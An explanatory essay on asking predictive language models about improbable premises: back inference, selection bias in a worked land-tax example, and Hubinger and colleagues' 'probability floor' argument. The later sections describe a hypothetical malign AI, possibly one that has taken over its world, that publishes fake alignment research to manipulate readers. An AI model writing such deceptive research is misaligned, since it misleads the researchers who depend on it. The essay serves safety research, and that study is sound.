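# Asking a Predictive Model About Unlikely Policies

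## How a predictive model answers a question about a policy

A predictive model takes in what people or instruments have observed so far and outputs what they can expect to observe next. Weather services run such models on readings of pressure and wind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are plausibly predictive models too, since their developers first train them to predict text.

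Policymakers would like to ask such a model questions. For example, a finance minister considering a new tax might tell the model that the government adopted the tax in March, and then read its predictions for rents or employment over the following year. The statement that the model has to take as true is the *premise* of the question. When the premise is something that governments do every year, the answer may be good enough. An improbable premise causes trouble because it is also evidence about the events that led to it. The most likely cause may be a crisis, a coup or somebody's manipulation of the government, and the model will then predict the aftermath of that event rather than the effects of the tax alone.

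### From cameras to text

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers how people could safely use a very capable predictive model if nobody can look inside it to see how it represents the world. It starts from an example in a report by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others, in which a model predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief is going to take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, the correct prediction may be a picture of a diamond, just as it would be if no thief had come. To predict well, the model still needs internal variables for much that the camera never shows, including thieves and the wall behind the camera, because any of these may affect the picture later.

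On this account, the whole process by which events become training text serves as a language model's lens. People write about some events, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter part of it. In pre-training, the first phase of its development, the model learns to continue pieces of this text.

Continuing text well takes more than knowing grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model can't reliably continue that page without some procedure for multiplication. It also helps to work out who is writing, because a writer's traits and values persist from one document to the next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports the hypothesis that pre-training teaches models to simulate writers for this reason. Hubinger and colleagues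 think that modeling the writer alone would not be enough, since what people write also depends on their circumstances. They expect a capable model to represent the writer's surroundings in some detail and distant events more roughly, because extra detail about distant events adds little accuracy.

This is one of several interpretations of language models. Hubinger and colleagues list others, including that a model is a loose collection of heuristics or a deceptive agent seeking power. The products people use are further from this picture because developers also train the model to give helpful answers. Marks and colleagues hold that the model is still predictive after this training but now predicts the replies of one character, the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete that account is. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) puts more weight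 on the loss of the pre-trained model's flexibility in taking on whatever personality the context suggests. The difference could matter for policy questions, because a model that readily infers an author and setting from the prompt may just as readily infer the coup, while an assistant with one fixed voice may do this less.

### Conditioning and back inference

To *condition* on a premise is to keep only the possibilities in which the premise holds and to recompute the probabilities among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) shows this with a count. Of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during that year, so J. Doe, an American picked at random, had a 0.87 per cent probability of dying. Now add the premise that J. Doe was 75 or older. The calculation drops everyone younger, which leaves 1.36 million deaths among 16.6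 million people, or 8.2 per cent. In symbols, the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Nothing happened to J. Doe between the first figure and the second. The group of people that J. Doe might belong to got smaller.

Hubinger and colleagues see a prompt as restricting a language model to worlds in which the prompt appeared in its data. The continuation is then a sample of what else appears in the data in those worlds. The worlds are possible according to the model's probabilities, and this view doesn't require that they exist.

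The restriction applies to the past as well as the future. Suppose the premise is that someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow. The treasure was then almost certainly in the ground yesterday, because worlds without it contain no discovery and are excluded. The discovery does not cause the treasure to have been there. Reasoning from a premise to the earlier events most likely to have produced it is called *back inference*.

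The result of back inference depends heavily on what other information the model has. Hubinger and colleagues consider a case in which Evan Hubinger, the first author, moves out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to go home to his family, which is a sensible guess about a stranger but wrong here, because Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area. A model with a great deal of information about him might infer a more dramatic cause, an earthquake, because earthquakes are among the few things that even a very good predictor would fail to anticipate.

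The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. The *prior* probability of an explanation is its probability before the premise comes in, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. Odds compare two explanations by dividing the probability of one by that of the other. In odds form the rule reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

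In an example with invented numbers, the odds of a serious earthquake this year, against no earthquake, are 1 to 100, and Hubinger would have a 50 per cent chance of moving away after an earthquake. A model that takes him for an average resident might give him a 10 per cent chance of moving in a year without an earthquake. His move is then five times as likely with an earthquake as without one, so if he moves, the posterior odds of an earthquake are 5 to 100, or 1 to 20. If the model has enough information to put his chance of moving in such a year at one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio rises to 500 and the posterior odds become 500 to 100, or 5 to 1 in favour of an earthquake.

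Earthquakes are equally rare in both calculations. An earthquake is the more likely explanation in the second because the ordinary explanation has become even less probable. The same thing can happen with a policy. Its *reason for adoption* is whatever led to it, which could be ordinary politics, a crisis, a coup, manipulation or an AI in control. If ordinary politics almost never produces the policy, one of the other reasons may be more likely, however rare it is. The model has then inferred a *strange world*, in which the premise came about for an unusual reason.

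### A report that the policy passed

All this treats the premise as a plain fact, but a model that predicts what cameras will show takes only observations as input. It can be given the observation that a camera shows a diamond in the vault, but not the fact that the diamond is there. Hubinger and colleagues call a premise of this sort an *observation conditional*. For a language model, the observation is text. The sentence "Parliament adopted the tax in March" could come from a newspaper, a novel, an April Fools' post, or a prompt that someone wrote to see what the model would do. The model has to infer from the sentence whether the tax passed and, if it did, why. The less likely the policy, the weaker the first inference, because fiction and hoaxes become more probable sources of the sentence relative to a true report. The second inference weakens in the same way.

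More observations help, so a user can supply reports from several days and several newspapers. If developers have labelled their training text with web addresses and dates, a label can place the report on the New York Times's own site, which is better evidence than the newspaper's name at the top of a page. But a label is also an observation, and people can fake it or get it wrong.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the distinction into the training data. Most ordinary sources would be entered as records that a certain person made a certain claim on a certain date. The truth of the claim would be a separate variable, and the model would have to estimate its probability. A user could then ask about the tax itself instead of what people write about it. The paper states requirements for converting the data this way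 but does not yet include an algorithm for doing so. Even a perfect conversion would secure only the first inference, from report to fact. If an unlikely tax did pass, its passage would still be evidence about the people who passed it.

### Learning of a policy and adopting it

A minister who asks a predictive model about a tax is deciding whether to introduce it, and needs to know what effect that would have. The model instead predicts what to expect on *learning* that somebody has introduced the tax. The two answers differ whenever another factor influences both the decision and the outcome.

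The usual example is a barometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes a fall in air pressure that lowers the mercury and, shortly afterwards, causes a storm. Someone who sees the mercury drop should therefore expect a storm, but draining mercury from the tube would not cause one.

With policies, the mistake can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. If a town votes to build a flood wall, an insurer who hears of the vote might reasonably raise its forecast of flood damage there, because towns that build walls are mostly towns that expect floods, even though the wall itself reduces the damage. A councillor elsewhere who read that forecast as an estimate of the wall's effect would vote against building one.

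*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper on models that choose actions as well as predict them, gives an example small enough to calculate in full. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When told that the expert opened box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty. The model then has to pick a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. If it picks box 1 and treats that choice as though it had watched the expert make it, it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

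To get the right answer, the calculation has to treat the choice as an *intervention*. It cuts the link from the prize's location to the choice, so that the choice gives no information about the location and each box keeps its prior probability of one half. Opening box 1 then yields the prize with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. This calculation requires knowing what caused what, which can't be learned just from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, because those records don't include the hidden location that guided the expert's choice. If the model does have the location among its inputs, observing the choice and intervening on it lead to the same prediction, because the choice adds no information about the location.

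The minister is in the same position as the uninformed chooser and needs to know the *effect of the policy*, meaning the difference the policy makes when everything that led up to it stays the same. A prediction that conditions on adoption mixes this effect with whatever adoption indicates about the country.

A user can ask a language model directly for a policy's effect. The likely continuation of "What would this tax do to rents?" is something an economist might write, and an economist who answers that question normally means the tax's effect, so the coup doesn't distort the answer. But this also limits the answer to what the predicted economist could have worked out, and part of the appeal of a very capable predictive model is that it might forecast the world better than economists do.

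### Wrong advice and hostile text

A strange world can do harm in two ways, which call for different precautions. The first is wrong advice. The model predicts emigration and a collapse in investment, and the minister mistakes these for effects of the tax and rejects a good policy. The prediction may still be faultless. If governments adopt this tax only after coups, then anyone who hears that it has been adopted should expect soldiers in the streets, and a more accurate model will predict them with more confidence. This can happen without a hostile party or a sophisticated model, since a table of past cases could mislead the minister in the same way.

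Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar harm when they consider using a predictive model to plan. Someone who always picks the action with the most happy people in the forecast could choose one that only makes people look happy on camera. As with the minister, a correct prediction leads to a bad choice, though here the cause is the difference between what the camera shows and what is true, rather than the reasons a policy is adopted. They conclude that direct planning would probably require some access to the model's internal picture of the world, and they concentrate on other uses. A minister who compares the forecasts for two taxes and picks the better one is planning directly.

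The other harm comes from the text the model produces. Some questions call for a document, such as a research paper or a detailed plan for carrying out the policy. If the most likely author of that document in the inferred world is a hostile AI, the model will output its best guess at what a hostile AI would write, which could manipulate whoever reads it. This can happen even if the model is neither hostile nor especially capable. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who does their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice it would be unwise to trust. Their main example is a premise about a sudden solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

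A forecast that consists of a single number, such as 7 per cent unemployment, can easily be wrong advice but leaves almost no room for manipulation. A forty-page plan can be wrong and can also manipulate its reader. A biased number does nothing until somebody acts on it, and a reader who understands the bias can correct for it first. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume, however, that just looking at text from a predicted superintelligence is already fatal.

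## A land tax adopted within a month: a worked example

To correct a biased forecast, a reader needs some idea of how large the bias is. In the following example, the bias is more than ten times as large as the effect of the policy. All the numbers are invented.

A finance minister asks a predictive model what will happen to the economy if the country replaces its income tax with a tax on land within one month. We assume that the land tax adds 2 percentage points to growth over the next five years, whatever state the country is in. The model's probabilities take this into account, so the minister should get an answer of +2 percentage points.

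Governments hardly ever change their main tax in a month. The model includes four states of the country that could lead to such a change: ordinary politics, an economic crisis, a coup, and control of the government by an AI system or a human manipulator. It assigns each state a prior probability and a chance that the country adopts the tax in that state. It also forecasts five-year growth without the tax.

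| Reason for adoption | Prior probability | Chance of adoption within a month | Adopters among a billion countries | Posterior probability | Growth without the tax | Growth with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary politics | 0.9889 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 989 | 20% | +10% | +12% |
| Crisis | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% | −5% | −3% |
| Coup | 0.001 | 2 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 40% | −15% | −13% |
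| AI or manipulator in control | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 20% | −40% | −38% |

The fourth column applies Bayes' rule by counting. In a billion imaginary countries like this one, 988.9 million have ordinary politics, and one in a million of those adopts the tax, or 989 countries. Only a million countries have a coup, but two in a thousand of those adopt it, or 2,000 countries. Altogether, 4,989 countries adopt the tax, so the posterior probability of a coup is 2,000 divided by 4,989, or 40 per cent.

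Predicted growth with adoption is the average over the adopters:

0.2 × 12 − 0.2 × 3 − 0.4 × 13 − 0.2 × 38 ≈ −11.

Learning that the country did not adopt the tax tells the model almost nothing, since almost no country does. The prior probabilities therefore serve as the weights for the other forecast:

0.9889 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 − 0.001 × 15 − 0.0001 × 40 ≈ +9.8.

The land tax raised growth by 2 points in every one of the 4,989 countries that adopted it, but the minister subtracts one forecast from the other and concludes that the tax lowers growth by 21 points. Adding the premise raises the combined probability of the three unusual states from 1.1 to 80 per cent.

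The same thing happens when people read reports of marvels. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability, discusses a published experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. Chance would give about 7,420, and her score was 25.8 standard deviations above that. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, telepathy would be overwhelmingly more probable. But the score could also come from recording errors, a hidden mirror, selective reporting or fraud. Jaynes considers each of these more probable than telepathy beforehand, and any of them could produce the score about as easily. The more improbable the score is by chance, the stronger the case for deception, as with the earthquake and the move out of the Bay Area. Similarly, the land tax is two thousand times as likely after a coup as in ordinary politics.

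### The same tax within ten years

Suppose the minister asks instead what happens if the country adopts the tax within ten years. That is enough time for the tax to pass through ordinary politics, with commissions and perhaps an election or two. Let the chance of adoption be 1 per cent in ordinary politics and 2 per cent in each of the other states, and keep the same priors for simplicity.

| Reason for adoption | Chance of adoption within ten years | Posterior probability |
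|---|---|---|
| Ordinary politics | 1% | 97.8% |
| Crisis | 2% | 2.0% |
| Coup | 2% | 0.2% |
| AI or manipulator in control | 2% | 0.02% |

Predicted growth is now +11.6 with adoption and +9.8 without it, so the apparent effect is +1.8, close to the true +2. The unusual states are still twice as likely as ordinary politics to produce the tax, but a factor of two still leaves a coup unlikely when its initial probability was one in a thousand.

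The longer deadline raised the chance of adoption in every state: by a factor of ten thousand for ordinary politics, ten for a coup, and only two for an AI or manipulator in control, which could have acted within the month anyway. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that a short deadline leaves less time for something strange to develop, but the strange explanation may still become more likely on balance if people could hardly have done the thing in that time.

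Keeping the priors fixed helps the ten-year forecast, because a decade also leaves more time for crises and coups. If each of the three unusual states were ten times as probable, the apparent effect would fall to about +0.5, which still has the right sign but is only a quarter of the true effect.

### The formula for selection bias

Economists and medical researchers have long had a formula for this error. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, introduces it with American survey data from 2005. People rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The average was 2.79 among those who had spent a night in hospital in the past year and 2.07 among those who had not. The more obvious explanation for the difference is that sick people go to hospital, though hospitals may also harm some patients.

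To write this down, let A stand for adoption of the policy. Let Y₁ be the outcome a country would have with the policy and Y₀ the outcome the same country would have without it. E means the average, weighted by probability. The difference between the model's two forecasts is then

E[Y₁ | A] − E[Y₀ | not A].

Subtracting E[Y₀ | A] and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the difference in two:

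E[Y₁ − Y₀ | A] + (E[Y₀ | A] − E[Y₀ | not A]).

The term before the plus sign is the average effect of the policy in the countries that adopt it. The term in brackets is the *selection bias*, the difference that would exist between adopters and the rest even if no country had the policy. For the one-month land tax, the effect is +2 and the selection bias is −22.9, so the apparent effect is −20.9.

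In the example, growth without the tax depends only on the reason for adoption. If g(r) is that growth for reason r, the bias is a sum over the reasons:

selection bias = Σ [P(r | A) − P(r | not A)] × g(r).

Each term is the change in a reason's probability multiplied by the growth associated with that reason. The probability of ordinary politics falls by 79 percentage points and the associated growth rate is 10, so its term is −7.9. The term is −1.0 for crisis, −6.0 for a coup and −8.0 for an AI or manipulator.

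The bias also arises in real data about governments. In *Why We Learn Nothing from Regressing Economic Growth on Policies* (2012), the economist Dani Rodrik argues that if governments choose policies systematically in response to economic or political objectives, we can't learn whether the policies work by comparing growth across countries with different policies.

### Improbability alone does no harm

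A model can correctly answer a question about an improbable policy if the policy's adoption gives no information about the state of the country. Suppose the land tax has the same one-in-a-billion chance of adoption in all four states. Each state's posterior probability then equals its prior. The model predicts growth of 11.8 with the tax and 9.8 without it, so the minister gets the correct answer of +2, even though the premise is about five thousand times less probable than the original one.

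The bias also disappears if the reasons have no bearing on growth. If the chances of adoption are as unequal as before but growth without the tax is 10 per cent in every state, the model still infers a probable coup, yet its forecast of the tax's effect is still right. So the bias arises only if the reasons differ in how likely they make the policy and also affect the outcome the minister asked about. The same inferred coup might distort a forecast of investment but not one of rainfall. Even when both conditions hold, a reason that goes with high growth could cancel one that goes with low growth.

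Survey statisticians have a version of the formula that separates the rarity of adoption from its connection with the outcome. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) presents an identity that Meng published in 2018 for samples in which people select themselves. Treating all possible countries as the population and the adopters as the sample, it reads

average among adopters − average among all = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

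Here f is the share of countries that adopt, σ is the standard deviation of growth without the tax across all countries, and ρ is the correlation between adoption and that growth. In the one-month example, f is about five in a million, so the square root is 448. With σ at 1.76, a correlation of only −0.029 produces the bias of −23. A correlation that small would probably be hard to see in a scatter plot.

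*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) applies the same identity to opinion polls. A self-selected sample of 2.3 million people, about 1 per cent of eligible American voters, might estimate Donald Trump's vote share no better than a random sample of about 400 people who all replied truthfully. By the paper's formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.005 between answering the poll and supporting him.

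The square root grows as adoption becomes rarer, but the one-in-a-billion tax still produces no bias, because equal chances of adoption make the correlation zero and the product is therefore zero. Even when the chances differ, making them all proportionally smaller doesn't change the bias. If every chance of adoption in the original table falls by a factor of 100, the square root rises tenfold, the correlation shrinks tenfold, and the bias stays the same. The bias for the land tax therefore depends on how improbable adoption is in ordinary politics relative to the other states.

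### A harmful policy that looks good

So far the reasons for adoption have made a good policy look bad, but they can also make a bad one look good. Suppose a government can assess a new tax every day from bank records, but only a very capable tax office would normally attempt this. The tax lowers five-year growth by 1 point everywhere because firms spend so much complying with it.

One country in ten has an unusually competent government, and its economy grows by 18 per cent without the tax. The other nine grow by 8 per cent without it. A competent government has a 9 in 10,000 chance of adopting the tax, and any other government has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Since the others are nine times as numerous, each group has the same number of adopters. On average, adopters would have grown by 13 per cent without the tax and grow by 12 per cent with it, while countries that don't adopt it grow by 9 per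 cent.

The tax therefore seems to add 3 points when it actually subtracts 1, because the selection bias is +4. This mistake may be harder to catch than the one about the land tax, partly because it involves a group of countries with better civil servants rather than a strange world. A forecast of economic collapse after a tax reform makes a minister look for other assumptions behind it, while 12 per cent growth looks like a decent result from a well-designed tax.

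### Choosing the worse of two policies

A minister usually has several options and may only need to know which is best, not the exact size of each effect. But the bias depends on who adopts each policy, so it can differ between options and change their ranking.

Suppose the alternative to the land tax is a rise in fuel duty that lowers five-year growth by 1 point. Governments of all kinds raise fuel duty, so assume the chance of a rise this month is 5 per cent in each of the four states. Its adoption then carries no information about the country. The model correctly predicts growth of 8.8 per cent if fuel duty rises, but it predicts −11 per cent if the land tax is adopted. A minister who follows the forecasts will raise fuel duty, although growth would be 3 points higher with the land tax.

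The minister has measured what philosophers who study rational choice call an act's news value, which is how good a sign the act is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes Gibbard and Harper's distinction between news value and an act's efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants. News of a rise in fuel duty is much better than news of a land tax adopted overnight, even though the land tax is more effective.

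Brian Skyrms and David Lewis each gave a formula for efficacy that shows where the two calculations differ. For every state of the world that the act can't influence, it takes the value of performing the act in that state and weights this by the state's probability P(K). Calculating news value for the same states would mean using P(K | A) instead. With the prior weights, the land tax scores

0.9889 × 12 − 0.01 × 3 − 0.001 × 13 − 0.0001 × 38 ≈ 11.8,

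and the fuel duty scores 8.8, which puts them in the right order. The growth figures for each state are the same as in the original table, and only the weights have changed.

Not everyone accepts efficacy as the guide to rational choice. The main dispute is over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a smaller visible sum alone. People who leave the visible money end up richer, and some philosophers conclude that leaving it is rational even though the choice can't affect what is in the box. The minister doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the question was what the land tax would do to growth, and the answer is +2 under either theory of choice.

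### What the example leaves out

The example's most convenient assumption is that the land tax has the same effect everywhere. A tax that works well under a settled government might do damage after a coup, when no one trusts the land register. If effects vary and the minister wants the average effect over all countries, the apparent effect contains a further error.

Causal Inference: The Mixtape's *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, another textbook chapter, has a table of ten imaginary cancer patients that shows this. Surgery would extend their lives by an average of 0.6 years compared with chemotherapy. A perfect doctor knows how long each patient would live under either treatment and chooses the better one for each. The five surgery patients then live 7 years on average and the five chemotherapy patients 7.4 years, so surgery appears to cost 0.4 years. The full account is

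−0.4 = 0.6 − 4.8 + 3.8.

The −4.8 is selection bias, because the patients who got surgery would have done very badly on chemotherapy. The +3.8 arises because these patients also gained more from surgery than the others would have. In the chapter, it equals the difference between the average gain from surgery among surgery patients (4.4 years) and among chemotherapy patients (−3.2 years), multiplied by the share of patients who had chemotherapy (one half).

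For the land tax, suppose the effect is +2 in ordinary politics but −6 in the three other states. The average effect over all countries is still +1.9, since nearly all of them have ordinary politics. Selection bias is −22.9 as before, and the uneven effects add another −6.3, so the tax appears to have an effect of −27.3 points. Some of that would be real harm done by the tax in countries where soldiers or a manipulator had imposed it.

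The example also skips the step of inferring from a report of the tax that the country adopted it. If a false report of such a tax has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing, and a true adoption is always reported, a single report leaves only a one-in-three probability that the country adopted the tax. Predicted growth would then be about +3 per cent, because the prediction averages over strange worlds with the tax and countries where nothing happened. That figure looks more reasonable than −11 per cent but is no better a guide to the tax's effects.

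Of the numbers in the one-month example, the chance of adoption in ordinary politics deserves the most attention. The next table varies that chance and keeps everything else the same.

| Chance in ordinary politics | Posterior probability of ordinary politics | Predicted growth with the tax | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 2% | −16.1% | −25.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | −11.1% | −20.9 |
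| 1 in 100,000 | 71% | +3.7% | −6.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | +10.9% | +1.1 |

In every row, the three unusual states together supply four adopters per million countries. These are most of the adopters when ordinary politics supplies fewer than four per million, but they barely affect the forecast when it supplies far more. The apparent effect turns positive once the chance of adoption in ordinary politics exceeds about 1 in 20,000, which is still very unlikely. As that chance approaches zero, the apparent loss never exceeds 26.6 points, because the forecast can't be worse than the average of the three unusual states.

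These are also the hardest numbers to estimate. Nobody could use records of past tax reforms to tell a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand, yet the predicted growth changes by almost 15 points between them. The forecast also depends heavily on the rarest state, an AI or manipulator in control, which has a prior of one in ten thousand. If the model had left this state out and counted those countries under ordinary politics, it would have predicted −4.3 per cent instead of −11.1.

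Each reason's posterior probability depends on its prior multiplied by the chance of adoption given that reason, so a coup that was ten times rarer but ten times more likely to bring in the tax would leave the posteriors practically unchanged. A reason's influence on the forecast also depends on the growth that would follow. The AI or manipulator has half the posterior probability of the coup but lowers the forecast by about the same amount, 10 points relative to average growth, because the outcome is so much worse. Corrections that hold the reasons fixed, choose the policy by lot or make the premise less improbable all have to change these posterior probabilities.

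## Conditioning on an early solution to AI alignment

Hubinger and colleagues, who gave the warning about strange worlds, wanted more from a predictive model than a growth forecast. They proposed using one to obtain research on AI alignment. A user would tell the model that somebody has already published the research and have it predict the text. The model might instead predict a text written by a hostile AI.

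The idea is slightly older than their paper. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) credits it to Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. Discussion of *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022) had also raised the question of how a user could place future research in the past when a malicious AI might be its most likely source.

In the simplest version, the user gives the model the first page of a paper that claims to solve the alignment problem and lets the model continue it. If people in the worlds where that paper exists have solved the problem, the user can copy their solution even though nobody in the real world has done the work. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub [Hubinger], 2022) describes a longer prompt. It would open with invented press statements, news articles and papers about a world where everyone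 had agreed to work on alignment, and end with the title of a survey of the resulting research.

Hubinger and colleagues want the predicted authors to be human, because they think text by people, even very unusual people, is fairly safe to read. One way to get better human research is to ask for future work, such as posts from 2050 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. But a model that has only seen text from the past may treat such a post as a recent one with a false date. In that case, asking for a full solution means conditioning on one already existing.

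### Who would write the solution

Hubinger and colleagues think people are very unlikely to produce a full solution even within a year. The model still has to account for the document, and every explanation is unlikely. People may have solved the problem much faster than anyone expected, or a malign AI far more capable than people may already exist in secret and have written the document to manipulate its readers.

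The paper compares this with chess. In 1990, anyone who found a record of an exceptionally strong game could infer that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly been played by a machine, because programs had overtaken people. Similarly, as AI systems improve, an excellent piece of research becomes more likely to have an AI author. The growing amount of AI-written text on the internet also makes an AI author more likely for work of any quality.

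The chess analogy supports only part of the conclusion, though. Chess programs are well known, and a game played by one does no harm. Inferring that a malign AI wrote the alignment paper requires assuming both that an unannounced AI exists and that it is hostile. An aligned AI might also write a good solution.

A malign AI has a motive to write alignment research. If people use predictive models to obtain such research, the AI can influence them by publishing work that would mislead anyone who saw a prediction of it. As james.lucassen and evhub explain, this could work even in worlds where the AI doesn't exist, because people there might build an AI from the malign AI's designs. They imagine an AI that has taken over its own world and spends a thousand years getting people to do fake alignment research, using very little of what it controls.

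Only some malign AIs would have to act this way. The model only has to represent the possibility that such AIs exist and might try to deceive people, so its training data need not contain any text by one. Since the premise makes a malign AI more probable, Hubinger and colleagues expect predictive models to predict such AIs before anyone has built one.

### The probability floor

Bayes' rule shows how improbable the premise has to be for the malign AI to become the better explanation. Let m be the model's prior probability that a malign AI already exists, and let q be the chance that such an AI would produce the premise. Together they give the strange explanation a probability of m × q. Let r be the probability that there is no such AI and the premise comes about in the ordinary way. Then

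P(malign AI | premise) = mq / (mq + r).

The two explanations are equally likely when r = mq. When r is below this value, called the *probability floor*, the strange explanation is more likely than the ordinary one.

Suppose m is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The table shows the posterior probability of a malign AI for three premises and three values of q.

| Probability of the premise by the ordinary route | q = 1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
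|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 50% | 1% |

Hubinger and colleagues have the column for q = 1 in mind. If the premise has a 1 in 100 chance of coming true by ordinary means, as perhaps a useful advance on one part of the problem would, the probability of a malign AI is 1 per cent. If the premise is a full solution next year, with a one in a million chance, that probability is 99 per cent. As users ask for more, people become less likely to achieve it, but the prior probability of an AI that can fake anything stays the same.

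The right comparison is between the floor and the probability of the ordinary route alone. If a malign AI would certainly produce the premise, the premise's total probability is at least m however hard the task is, because the AI alone contributes m.

james.lucassen and evhub use the odds form of the rule. If a premise has probability x in a world without a malign AI, and q is 1, then conditioning on the premise multiplies the odds of a malign AI by 1/x. The 1 in 100 premise therefore raises the odds from about 1:10,000 to 1:100.

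Both m and r are the model's probabilities, and the user's own estimates may be quite different. Hubinger and colleagues point out that uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could be enough to make m quite high by the time anyone has such a powerful model. The user could also overestimate r. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that understands international politics well enough to consider a major nuclear war extremely unlikely. A user who thinks such a war is fairly plausible might choose it as a premise without realising that its probability is below the floor. If the question is about the future, the user could first ask the model how probable the premise is, but this may be much harder if the question is about a different version of the present.

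### Above the floor

A premise above the floor can still be dangerous. If each document has a 1 per cent posterior probability of being written by a malign AI, a user who reads a hundred independently drawn documents has a 63 per cent chance of reading at least one by a malign AI, which Hubinger and colleagues assume is enough for disaster.

The total risk is lower if the user is unsure whether the model attributes such papers to people or to an AI, while the model attributes all of them to the same source. Later documents then add no risk beyond that of the first. However, james.lucassen and evhub warn that a malign AI could reduce this protection by hiding its traces on the internet. Hiding wouldn't change the average probability the model assigns to such an AI existing, but it would make the model less certain in each case, so the predicted author would vary more from document to document.

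A user also can't get around the floor by asking for the research in small steps and feeding each result back to the model. A year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than after a year of work. If each of three advances independently has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing by ordinary means, a prompt containing all three has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, which moves the user from the top row of the table to the bottom. Hubinger and colleagues expect this decline to stop at some point, because the model will correctly attribute the earlier research to a predictive model like itself. They don't find that reassuring, since it might treat the most likely such model as misaligned.

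Better evidence can also make the prediction more dangerous. People can write a paper called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" that contains no solution. Suppose that next year there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone publishes such a paper, a one in a million chance that people publish a real solution, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a malign AI publishes a fake solution. Given only the title, the model assigns a probability of about 0.1 per cent to a malign AI having written the paper, and will almost certainly predict a harmless, useless one.

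The user can try to get a better paper by adding technical reviews, news reports and cryptographically signed endorsements from alignment researchers, which Hubinger and colleagues suggest for excluding jokes and fiction. Suppose only one bad human paper in ten million would attract all this, while a real solution or a malign AI's clever fake always would. The evidence then rules out nearly all the bad human papers but none of the fakes. A real solution is now a thousand times more probable than before, but still only at 1 per cent, while a malign AI's fake is at 99 per cent.

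### Would a malign AI produce this premise?

So far we have assumed that q is one or close to it. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by supposing that the malign AI knows which observations people will use as premises and can make the world match them. They note that if the AI is less likely to do so, the floor falls accordingly.

A value near one is plausible for an alignment paper. The people who would ask for such a paper are the people the AI aims to influence, and they have publicly discussed what they would ask for. The AI also only needs to publish text, which takes little effort.

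Hubinger and colleagues don't apply the argument to ordinary policies such as a land tax, where it is much weaker. An AI that controls a government could adopt any of thousands of policies, and it has no obvious reason to choose the one a particular minister will ask about, especially since a growth forecast leaves little room for manipulation.

In the earlier example of the one-month land tax, q was 1 in 100, and an AI or manipulator was about as likely an explanation as ordinary politics. With q = 1, its posterior probability would be 96 per cent. If the AI chose at random among ten thousand policies, q would be 1 in 10,000 and the posterior would be 0.25 per cent.

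The minister would still get a strange answer, because the posterior probability of a coup would be 50 per cent and predicted growth would be about −4 per cent. Coups and crises can lead to unusual taxes even when nobody is trying to influence a predictive model, so the floor for a policy has to include every unusual reason for adopting it. In the land-tax example, the floor is four in a million, and the AI contributes only a quarter of that.

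Two considerations could raise q for a policy such as a land tax. If the premise is a report that the tax passed, the AI can fake the report without changing the tax system. An AI as powerful as the one james.lucassen and evhub imagine might also adopt the tax for very little benefit, because doing so would take it almost no effort, though it would still need some reason to pick that tax.

Users might be able to lower q by making their questions unpredictable. In a comment on the post by james.lucassen and evhub, Adam Jermyn suggested preparing ten premises that would serve equally well and choosing one at random. An AI that had to guess which one would be right at most one time in ten.

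James Lucassen replied with an example in which choosing a premise at random is no better than using a broader one. The example has four mutually exclusive premises, each with a 1 in 8 chance of coming true without a malign AI. If the user picks one at random, a malign AI has a 1 in 4 chance of having made that one come true, so conditioning on it doubles the odds of a malign AI. The user could instead condition on any one of the four coming true. This has a 1 in 2 chance without a malign AI and is certain with one, so the odds also double. Jermyn accepted the point and concluded that users should choose the least specific premise that serves their purpose, though Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random choice.

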